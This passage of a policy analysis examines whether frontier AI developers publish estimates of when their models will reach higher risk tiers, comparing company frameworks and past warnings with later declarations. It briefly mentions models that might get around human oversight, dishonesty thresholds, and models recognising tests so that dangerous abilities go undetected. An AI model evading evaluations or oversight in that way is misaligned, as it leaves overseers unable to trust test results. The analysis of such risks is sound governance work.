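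Overall, these laws discourage precise forecasts. The attorney general can test a published probability, but a range such as "between 2027 and 2031" is very hard to prove misleading, and a framework with no forecast breaks no rule. Leaving out a forecast could still make a company's other statements misleading. If Northgate wrote that its models were "well below" Tier 3 while its staff expected to cross the threshold within two months, the statement might be true that day and still be misleading.

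A company that has signed the EU Code also has to decide whether to write one framework or two. METR's sample shows how easily they combine. The August 2025 edition already had a section on timelines almost seven weeks before SB 53 became law. The November edition, which aims to satisfy both sets of rules, kept that section and added one on risks from internal use. If Northgate published such a document in California, its European estimates would become public statements there, unless it could justify redacting them as trade secrets. Even then, it would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why. Its lawyers would find it safer to keep the estimates in a separate document for the AI Office.

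### How a forecast could still become compulsory

New York has the shortest route to requiring developers to report when they expect to reach higher risk tiers. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Pozza and colleagues note that it can make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. The law lists sending frameworks to the office as one example but doesn't mention forecasts. The list is open, so the office could propose a rule on timing estimates without a new law. Even a rule that only required developers to submit their full frameworks might bring in some estimates, because any company that used one framework for both Europe and New York would be submitting its estimates too.

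Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement must contain "all the information required" by the state office, but the items the laws list are names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer would surely object if an official also required a forecast of its next model.

California would probably need new legislation. Its Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations from January 2027, but only on whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers. The New York and Illinois offices can recommend changes to any part of their laws, in yearly reports starting in 2028 and 2029.

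Federal policy could end these state requirements. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an April analysis by a law firm, describes an executive order from President Trump directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". His National Policy Framework for AI also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national version of SB 53, the outcome ARI warned against, developers would still not have to give a date for reaching a higher risk tier, and New York's office could lose its power to ask for one.

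## What published frameworks say about timing, 2025–2026

US state laws let developers choose whether to publish a forecast of when they will reach a higher risk tier, and signatories of the EU Code send their estimates to the AI Office instead of the public. OpenAI and Anthropic published new framework documents in 2026, but neither company gave a date, range or probability for reaching its next risk tier. Reviewers who described the frameworks of Google, xAI and Meta mentioned no such estimate either, but their reviews had no category for one.

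### The audit

Most of the evidence on companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic comes from outside reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) is one of a set of tables comparing eight companies' practices with the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025.

No company in the table below is known to have published a timing estimate. "None" means the published text contains no estimate. "None reported" is weaker evidence, because it means only that the Future of Life Institute described the framework without mentioning one. The last column gives the closest thing to a statement about the future.

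| Company | Public document | Timing estimate | Closest statement about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | None | Conditions under which a model's risks might stop being acceptable |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | None | Public goals for safeguards, and plans for monitoring risks |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before January 2026 | None mentioned in Anthropic's description | A tiered system for evaluating capabilities |
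| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 (3.1 followed on 17 April 2026) | None reported | Tests that warn when a model may reach a threshold before the next round |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | None reported | A plan to publish an employee survey about future AI developments |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Policies on METR's December 2025 list | Not established | Not established |
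| Mistral AI | No policy on METR's December 2025 list | Nothing public to assess | Nothing public to assess |
| Meta (did not sign the Code) | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 14 July 2025 | None reported | Levels of risk at which it would withhold a model or stop developing it |

### OpenAI's summary for Europe and California

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) released it about two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

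OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control. A Tier 2 cyber model removes bottlenecks for small groups of attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 cyber model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

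These tiers would be a reasonable basis for a timing estimate. But OpenAI does not state in the document which tier its models have reached, so readers can't tell which one the company should be forecasting. The document also has no equivalent of the timelines section in METR's sample framework.

The closest wording appears in a passage about approving models. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This resembles the Code's phrase "reasonably foresee", but it applies to an existing model and covers conditions rather than dates. For example, Northgate might write that its justification would fail if somebody gave its Tier 2 model better hacking tools. That would be useful to know, but it would not be an estimate of when Northgate will reach Tier 3.

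OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a precaution for existing models rather than a forecast about later ones.

The missing tiers for harmful manipulation may matter more than the missing dates. The Code requires signatories to define tiers for this risk, but OpenAI has published none. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after launch may work better than testing before launch. That may be right, but monitoring does not define an event whose timing can be forecast. If OpenAI's full framework also lacks a manipulation tier, it cannot properly estimate timing for that risk.

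The document also covers fewer models than the Code's forecasting clause. OpenAI applies it to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight, while the Code's estimate covers any model the company will have. If OpenAI trained a more dangerous cyber model and kept it for its own staff, the estimate would cover it, but the document's processes might not.

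OpenAI still bases its safety decisions on its older Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that this framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document uses the much lower bar in California's law. A forecast for a threshold in one document would therefore need some adjustment before it applied to the other.

### Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports

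Anthropic explains in version 3.4 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses separate documents where the law requires something more or different. It wrote one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control by AI models, but its description mentions neither timing estimates nor harmful manipulation. Because of these separate documents, the lack of a date in the voluntary policy is not evidence that Anthropic has broken the Code.

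The voluntary policy is still the fullest public account of how the company thinks about future dangers. Since its February 2026 rewrite, it has centered on two kinds of document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Report.

The Roadmap sets out Anthropic's goals for its work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. It promises to report whether it meets them, to avoid weakening a goal just because it cannot reach it, and to keep old versions of the Roadmap online. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

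Outsiders can check goals like these, unlike the forecasts Anthropic promised in 2023. But a Roadmap goal describes what Anthropic will do and doesn't estimate when its models will reach a given capability. Suppose Northgate publishes a goal of vetting all its customers by December 2027. Readers can see in January 2028 whether it succeeded. But if Northgate privately expects a Tier 3 model in September 2027, the safeguard will be three months late, and nobody outside the company can see the delay coming.

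Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They describe its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and discuss whether it has crossed any of its thresholds. Each report must also outline the company's plans to keep monitoring and reducing risks, under the heading "Looking forward". Anthropic could include a forecast there, but its policy does not require one. The policy also does not require the informal forecasts of test results that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

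A Risk Report can disclose that Anthropic has crossed a threshold only after it has done so, so outsiders who need time to prepare get no advance notice. If Anthropic finds that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring a timing estimate in its appendix on competitors. One commitment there applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, or "will imminently develop" one. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" do the same. If both conditions hold, Anthropic will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

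To apply this commitment, Anthropic has to estimate when its own models and its competitors' models will reach the threshold, whereas the Code covers only the company's own models. But the appendix gives readers no usable estimate, and Anthropic does not promise to publish one. It also does not define "imminently" or "soon", so two executives could read the same evidence and disagree about whether six months is "soon". Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitment applies.

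The Roadmap and the Risk Reports do not amount to a timing estimate, and the 2026 rewrite arguably makes the lack of one more serious. The 2023 promise to pause had made dates less necessary, but Anthropic has since made its commitments to pause depend on what its competitors do. It argues that a unilateral pause could let the least careful developers set the pace, although it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If a pause is less certain, it matters more that safeguards are ready on time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice. The same argument would favour publishing a timing estimate and admitting that it is rough.

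Anthropic's thresholds also fit the Code's clause badly because they are not arranged in successive levels. In March 2025, the company dropped its commitment to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The Code assumes that they do, so Anthropic presumably has to define its tiers for regulators differently from its voluntary thresholds.

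### Google, xAI and Meta

According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 of Google's framework still relies on the early warning evaluations the company introduced in 2024.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, never more than nine months apart. A timing estimate in the framework would therefore stay fairly current if Google updated it each time. Google also shares information privately with governments when a model has reached a threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. These notices, too, concern models that already exist.

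xAI has the most precise thresholds of the five companies whose frameworks the Future of Life Institute examined. For biological and chemical weapons, its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, they must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The Future of Life Institute adds that xAI has not linked these numbers to specific safeguards or to scenarios in which harm might occur.

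xAI's thresholds are easy to check but nearly useless for forecasting, because they measure how a model behaves, which xAI can change through training. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it passes the test, as does a model that knows nothing about chemistry. If xAI predicted when it would exceed the 1 in 20 threshold, it would be predicting a failure of its safeguards rather than an increase in its models' capabilities. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities, so xAI would need different thresholds to give a meaningful estimate.

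xAI may eventually publish something more useful. In the August 2025 version, it said it intended to publish a survey of its employees about important future developments in AI, subject to redactions. Signatories may take surveys into account when they make their estimates, and xAI's staff know things about its next models that outsiders do not. To count as evidence for a timing estimate, though, the survey would have to ask about a defined tier and a deadline. A question about whether AI will transform the economy would not help the AI Office much.

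Meta has no duty to forecast when its models will reach higher risk levels. It releases a model at the "moderate" level, withholds one at "high", and stops development at "critical". A model is critical if it can "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario. The date a model will reach this threshold is very hard to forecast because it depends on competitors as well as on Meta's own progress. If another company releases an equally capable model first, Meta's model might no longer be unique.

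### Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

Microsoft and Amazon are on METR's list of companies with a published policy, but the Future of Life Institute left both out of its comparison. Stelling and colleagues score all twelve companies on the list in a paper discussed below, but their table has no heading for timing. The reviews therefore leave open whether either company published a timing estimate.

Mistral signed the whole Code but is not on METR's list. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary, so Mistral could have sent a full framework to the AI Office without publishing anything. An outsider cannot tell whether it did.

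### What the independent reviews measured

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison gives no scores. Each row paraphrases part of the Code and summarises what eight companies do about it. The rows on identifying risks, setting thresholds and governance cover many of the Code's measures, including the one on updating frameworks, but none covers timing estimates. The Institute found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although Z.ai, under the name Zhipu.ai, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one before the next summit.

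The comparison is also already out of date. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. For OpenAI, it used the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had not yet written its document for Europe.

The December 2025 paper by Stelling and colleagues does give scores. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers, from the risk management organisation SaferAI, gave a score, a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They grouped the criteria into four areas:

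| Area | Median score | Score a company would get by copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

None of the 13 headings in the results is about forecasting. The nearest covers monitoring risks continuously against preset thresholds, which is closer to a warning test than to a forecast. So there is no published score for how well any company estimates when it will reach a higher tier.

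All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company cannot usefully predict when it will reach a tier described in such terms. This vagueness may partly explain why risk analysis has the lowest ceiling of the four areas, since the companies have few good examples to copy from each other.

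Even if the assessment had included a forecasting criterion, it might not have separated good estimates from bad ones, because it measured whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. Northgate's five-year range could have scored as well as its full probability distribution. Stelling and colleagues, who conducted the assessment, also warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

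### The five tests

A framework that does not estimate when the developer will reach a higher risk tier fails the tests on giving a range or probability, giving reasons, and providing the estimate in time to inform a decision. The published frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such estimate, and those from Google, xAI and Meta probably do not either. The companies differ on the other two tests, defining a checkable event and keeping good records, because neither requires a forecast. A company that does both could add an informative estimate fairly easily.

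OpenAI's Tier 2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons is easier to check because it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't shift as search engines and other AI models improve. Its cyber tiers are less precise, since "many" well-defended systems could mean five or fifty. OpenAI sets levels of test performance in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a tier, but its framework does not include those levels.

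Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research partly with numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of progress, which already counted in 2024, also crosses the threshold if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has to judge how much of the speedup came from AI, which an outsider would struggle to check.

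xAI's numbers are checkable but measure the wrong thing for this purpose, and the Future of Life Institute describes Google's and Meta's thresholds as qualitative.

Scoring a forecast later requires a definition that stays the same or a record of how it changed. Anthropic altered or clarified its thresholds in April, May and July 2026. The July change, for example, established that AI tools do not cross the research threshold if they merely prevent a slowdown. Scoring a March forecast against the July definition might therefore give the wrong answer. But Anthropic keeps old versions online and gives reasons for each change, so a reader could score the forecast against the original wording.

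OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. It also warns that its loss-of-control tiers, except those for AI that improves itself, "may evolve substantially", so a forecast for those tiers could go out of date even if OpenAI's models do not change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and they argued that outsiders need change logs to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

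### No public estimate, or no estimate at all

OpenAI calls its document a summary, so a longer version should exist. It may contain a careful probability distribution of dates for every tier, a vague range like Northgate's "between 2027 and 2031", or no timing estimate. The public summary would be the same in each case.

It is more likely than not that OpenAI has given the AI Office some estimate for the risks that have tiers. Leaving it out would be an obvious breach of the Code, while a vague range would be easy to write and hard to challenge. This inference rests only on the companies' incentives and doesn't show whether the estimate is any good.

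Companies could remove some of the doubt without revealing a date. For example, OpenAI could add this sentence to its summary: "Our full framework contains estimates for three risks, which we have removed because they are commercially sensitive." Anthropic already does something similar with its Risk Reports. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose each redaction in the public version, usually with a brief reason. Outside reviewers who see the full text can also comment on whether the redactions were reasonable.

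### The reasons companies give for saying little

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in these documents why it published no timing estimate. They do explain why they are cautious about other details.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In a 2024 review of its own policy, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the 6x safety margin it had promised. It had relied on rough predictions, and noted that it might later need quantitative ones. By February 2026, it found it hard to rule out that its current models had reached one of the thresholds for automated research. A company that isn't sure whether it has reached one threshold will find it even harder to predict when it will reach the next.

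But uncertainty is a better reason for a wide estimate, which the Code allows, than for no estimate.

Anthropic says it redacts Risk Reports partly to protect intellectual property, including technical details and trade secrets. Some information is sensitive even inside the company, and since July Anthropic has had to share the full reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. A precise date for a next-generation model could easily be as sensitive as anything in those reports. Commercial secrecy is therefore the strongest of the reasons, but it applies less to rough estimates. An estimate such as "more likely than not within two years" would give a competitor almost no information about a particular training run.

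Public safety is a good reason to hide the contents of a test. Meta withholds details of how an attacker could carry out its threat scenarios, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic has shared its list of worrying CBRN capabilities only with selected organisations. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This reasoning doesn't apply to dates, since knowing that a company expects a Tier 3 model next year does not help anyone build a weapon.

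## Past warnings and forecasts compared with what happened

Companies do not include dates for reaching higher risk tiers in their published frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI have warned elsewhere that a higher tier was close. Most of these warnings appeared in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Four times since 2025, one of the two companies has then announced that it was treating a model as having reached the tier it had warned about. In each case, its first public warning came between 25 days and about five months before the announcement and gave no date or numerical probability.

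### Biological weapons

In February 2025, Anthropic tested whether its new model could help people with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. In one study described in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, novices who used the model planned somewhat better than those who did not, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for ASL-3, its next level of safeguards, but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

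This is a fairly good warning because it concerns a specific model and specific safeguards, and Anthropic gave its reasons. But "substantial" could mean 30% or 80%.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May, about three months later. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the February launch to protect its next top model with these safeguards whether or not they proved necessary. It then paid outsiders to try to break its new filters while they were running on the older model. If Anthropic had started in May, it would have had to delay the launch or skip that test.

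The three months also show how short a time "sufficiently far away" can be. Anthropic's old 6x margin would have provided about six months.

Anthropic's remark in September 2023 that its ASL-3 requirements may become relevant "in the next year or two" also held up, since it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections about 20 months later.

On 25 February 2025, OpenAI warned in its *Deep Research System Card* that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them at its "High" level. It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future". It also encouraged people outside the company to improve the physical security of dangerous materials.

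The next notice, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), came on 18 June. OpenAI now expected "upcoming" models to reach High, while o3, its leading reasoning model, remained below that level. It gave reporters no exact timeframe either, but said it expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

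On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model from the o3 family that can browse the web and run programs, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came 142 days after the February warning and 29 days after the June one. The company had been preparing its own safeguards since at least February, but people outside it had less time to act on the clearer June notice. OpenAI had invited government researchers and non-profit groups to a biodefence summit to discuss the risks, and scheduled it for July, the month the model launched.

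### Cyberattacks

Nine months later, OpenAI used almost the same sentence again in its *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* of 19 November 2025. The model did not reach High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In cybersecurity, High means that a model can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

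A notice on 10 December included OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'".

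The next coding model did not reach High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card*, also from December, repeated the November sentence. OpenAI treated the model after that as though it had reached High. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first High launch in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, 78 days after the November warning.

"In the near future" therefore meant 142 days for biology and 78 days for cyber, and only the cyber interval was under three months.

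OpenAI gave much less notice about Critical, its highest level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical for a forthcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run "over the past few days". In the post, it compared the announcement to its June 2025 biology notice and mentioned no earlier warning that Critical was near. Its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High.

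OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September, 25 days later, that Astra did meet the threshold. That period included 17 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing quickly, but it already had the model by 7 August, so its notice was not a forecast in the Code's sense. The six-month projection in OpenAI's 2023 example scenario would have counted as one.

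OpenAI responded to the short notice by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and delaying parts of the model's development and release. Software vendors, who could not slow the process, had 27 days to prepare for the release if they learned about Astra from the August notice, although OpenAI initially limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

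### The record

The table compares each public warning with the date the company declared the tier. The last column gives the company's reasons for the declaration.

| Developer and tier | Warning | Declaration | Lead time | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | September 2023: may become relevant "in the next year or two" | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | About 20 months | Precaution |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | February 2025: "substantial probability" for the next model | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | About 3 months | Precaution |
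| OpenAI, High in biology | 25 February 2025: "in the near future" | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 142 days | Precaution |
| OpenAI, High in biology | 18 June 2025: "upcoming" models | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 29 days | Precaution |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | 19 November 2025: "in the near future" | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78 days | Precaution |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | 10 December 2025: each new model "could" reach it | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | 57 days | Precaution |
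| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | 7 August 2026: cannot rule it out for Astra | 1 September 2026, Astra | 25 days | OpenAI's own tests |
| Google DeepMind, cyber threshold | November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro triggers an alert | None by February 2026 | At least 3 months so far | Not applicable |

Apart from Anthropic's remark in 2023, no warning came more than five months ahead. Five months is enough time to finish a filter that engineers are already building, but not to do the years of security planning that Anthropic expected ASL-4 to need.

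OpenAI also gave less notice each time in its first warnings for the three tiers, going from 142 days to 78 to 25. Three cases across two kinds of risk are too few to establish a trend. A simpler explanation for the 25-day notice is that OpenAI had not expected to reach Critical so soon.

The companies may well have had more notice than the public. OpenAI runs its dangerous capability tests during training as well as before launch, so its staff could have seen a score rising weeks before anyone outside did. If so, the lead times in the table are shorter than those the companies could have given in a confidential estimate.

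The table may also make the warnings look more accurate than they were, because searching backwards from the tiers that companies have declared will find warnings that came true. Warnings about tiers that nobody has reached are harder to find, because no later announcement refers back to them.

### Alerts at Google DeepMind

The one open case in the table comes from Google DeepMind's early warning tests. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces part of the company's February 2026 card. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and triggered the same alert. Google DeepMind judged that it was still below the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

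The alert is meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), so two alerts before any model has reached one are not false alarms. However, outsiders could not tell from either alert whether the CCL was one model away or four.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company studied several examples of serious cyberattacks, estimated with experts what each step costs an attacker, and considered how far foreseeable advances in AI could cut those costs. An analyst who has these estimates and a view of which steps AI will make cheaper next is close to being able to estimate roughly when a model will reach a higher risk tier.

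An old forecast might need reinterpreting if the developer has since changed its risk tiers. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels (CCLs) in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added a new kind of level in some areas, the "tracked capability level". Someone who predicted "the next tier" in early 2025 would now have to specify which kind of level they meant.

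### What counts as reaching a tier

Three of the four declarations were precautions. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before determining whether the model needed those safeguards. It explained that tests near a threshold take longer to interpret, and said it might return to the lower safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

OpenAI was in the same position with ChatGPT agent. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who "can't say for sure" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but who thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. OpenAI still lacked definitive evidence of this capability when it launched GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*, and it again applied the High safeguards. It applied the cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model was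 capable enough to need them.

These were sensible decisions, and they make the warnings very hard to score. Suppose a reader takes Anthropic's "substantial probability" to mean 70%. There are at least two events the forecast could be about:

- **Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to its next model.** This happened, so the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- **The next model really needs them.** In May 2025, nobody knew. If the answer was no, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

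Anthropic is a good forecaster by the first measure but might be a bad one by the second. The phrase "our next model" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4. Sonnet 4 improved less than Opus 4 and did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds.

A company also has some control over whether its warning comes true, because it both issues the forecast and decides the result. Once Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model regardless of the test results, the first event was practically certain. Companies probably have more incentive to find that a model falls just short of a tier than to declare the tier in order to look prescient, because safeguards are expensive and annoy customers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

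OpenAI has also used the statement that it cannot rule out a risk tier in two different ways. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber because it could not rule out High. In August, it warned that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, but declared Critical only later. If it had followed its February practice, it would have declared Critical on 7 August, with zero lead time. If it had instead handled GPT-5.3-Codex the way it handled Astra, it might have declared High weeks later or not at all.

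Astra is the only case in which the company claims to have shown that the model is past the threshold. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. It also used two previously unknown flaws during a test on 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI is reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real.

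Declaration dates can also be late, because tests show only a lower bound on a model's abilities, as OpenAI acknowledged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before launch. Precaution tends to make declarations too early, while weak tests tend to make them too late. It isn't possible to say which error is larger for any of the three precautionary cases.

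A developer could solve much of this by forecasting two events separately. Northgate might give a 60% chance that it will apply its Tier 3 safeguards to a model by September 2027, and a 35% chance that a model will break into 5 of the 20 programs by then. Anybody could check the first forecast against what happened, and the gap between the two would show how cautious Northgate intended to be.

### Outside forecasters

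People outside the companies have been more willing to give dates, and their dates have tended to be too late. The largest error was in biology. For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute reportedly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The typical expert expected this no earlier than about 2030. Tests in April 2025, as the Institute was preparing to publish, suggested that OpenAI's o3 could already do it, which would make the experts' forecast roughly five years too late.

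That error is bad, but it concerns a test score and does not show that the experts were five years wrong about danger. Passing a written exam on laboratory problems does not prove that someone can culture a virus. In June 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 was still below High, the level that concerns real help to a novice trying to make a weapon.

Forecasts of general abilities have also been too late, but by less. A forecaster who extended METR's public trend from August 2025, using the figures available then, would have predicted that models would reach an 8-hour time horizon at least six months later than they did.

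The dates of OpenAI's cyber tiers make a similar trap. Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium in cyber, on 25 February 2025. High followed 345 days later, and a forecaster who expected the next step to take as long would have put Critical in mid-January 2027. It came after 208 days, about four and a half months ahead of that date. (OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, so the steps may not be the same size.)

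Independent measurements might not have helped. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, OpenAI's models would have improved by a factor of only about 1.8 between reaching High and reaching Critical. Either the two tiers are closer together than they sound, or OpenAI's models improved faster than the trend.

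Not every outside method would have been late. In December 2025, anybody could have used the two published capture-the-flag scores. The usual way to extend a percentage that cannot exceed 100 is to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5's 27% is odds of 0.37, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% is odds of 3.2, so the odds rose by a factor of about 8.6 in three months. If that had continued, OpenAI's models would have reached:

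- 90% in early January 2026
- 95% in early February 2026
- 99% in mid-April 2026.

OpenAI declared High on 5 February. The match with 95% is luck, because High is not defined by a score on this test and 95% is an arbitrary threshold. But "probably between January and April" is a usable forecast, and making it took two numbers and a few minutes. It was more informative than "in the near future", and OpenAI could have written it.

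In February 2025, OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make biological threats, while the typical expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a date of about 2030. This doesn't show that the developers forecast better than the outsiders, because the predictions were of different events and OpenAI had much more information. It had just tested an early version of o3, and the experts had to guess what the companies would build.

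The developers' advantage seems to come from seeing their models early, and there is little evidence that they can predict further ahead than others. Each of their warnings since 2025 came after testing an existing model. For later years, as with Anthropic's "next year or two", the record has one prediction that turned out roughly right, which is too few to judge by.

Independent experts' long-run forecasts are also imprecise. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute for their report and concluded that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. A company could reasonably say the same about its own models five years from now. It has less excuse for being that vague about the next twelve months, because it knows which models it plans to train and has test results from its last few models.

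## What the EU AI Office does with the estimates

Signatories send their timing estimates to the AI Office in confidence. As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have publicly reported scoring, questioning or acting on any of them, though it may have done some of this privately. The closest thing to a documented use is a plan, discussed in March 2026, to ask the companies a set of questions about future risks and combine their answers. When the Office first used its new legal powers in August 2026, it seems to have asked about companies' existing safeguards and tests.

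### What an official could do with an estimate

Suppose that in October 2026 the Office receives Northgate's full estimate, which gives a 35% chance of a Tier 3 cyber model by the end of September 2027. Testing such a model would require a secure place to run it, realistic target systems and people who understand the results. If the Office needs nine months to arrange this, it should start around the end of 2026. An estimate of "between 2027 and 2031" would give it no reason to start in any particular month.

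The official could also ask Northgate why its Tier 3 safeguards are not ready, which of them exist today, and what it will do if the model is ready before they are. Signatories must act before a model's risks become unacceptable, and Northgate's safeguards take a year to build.

If Northgate's answers lack detail, the Office can send it a formal request for information. According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require documents and any other information needed to show that a provider complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

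Because of that warning, the AI Office could learn much more from a request than from a framework. A framework's estimate of "between 2027 and 2031" is vague but hard to call false. But if the official asks for Northgate's latest internal probability of having a Tier 3 model by September 2027, and Northgate's staff have written down 35%, answering "we cannot say" would be misleading.

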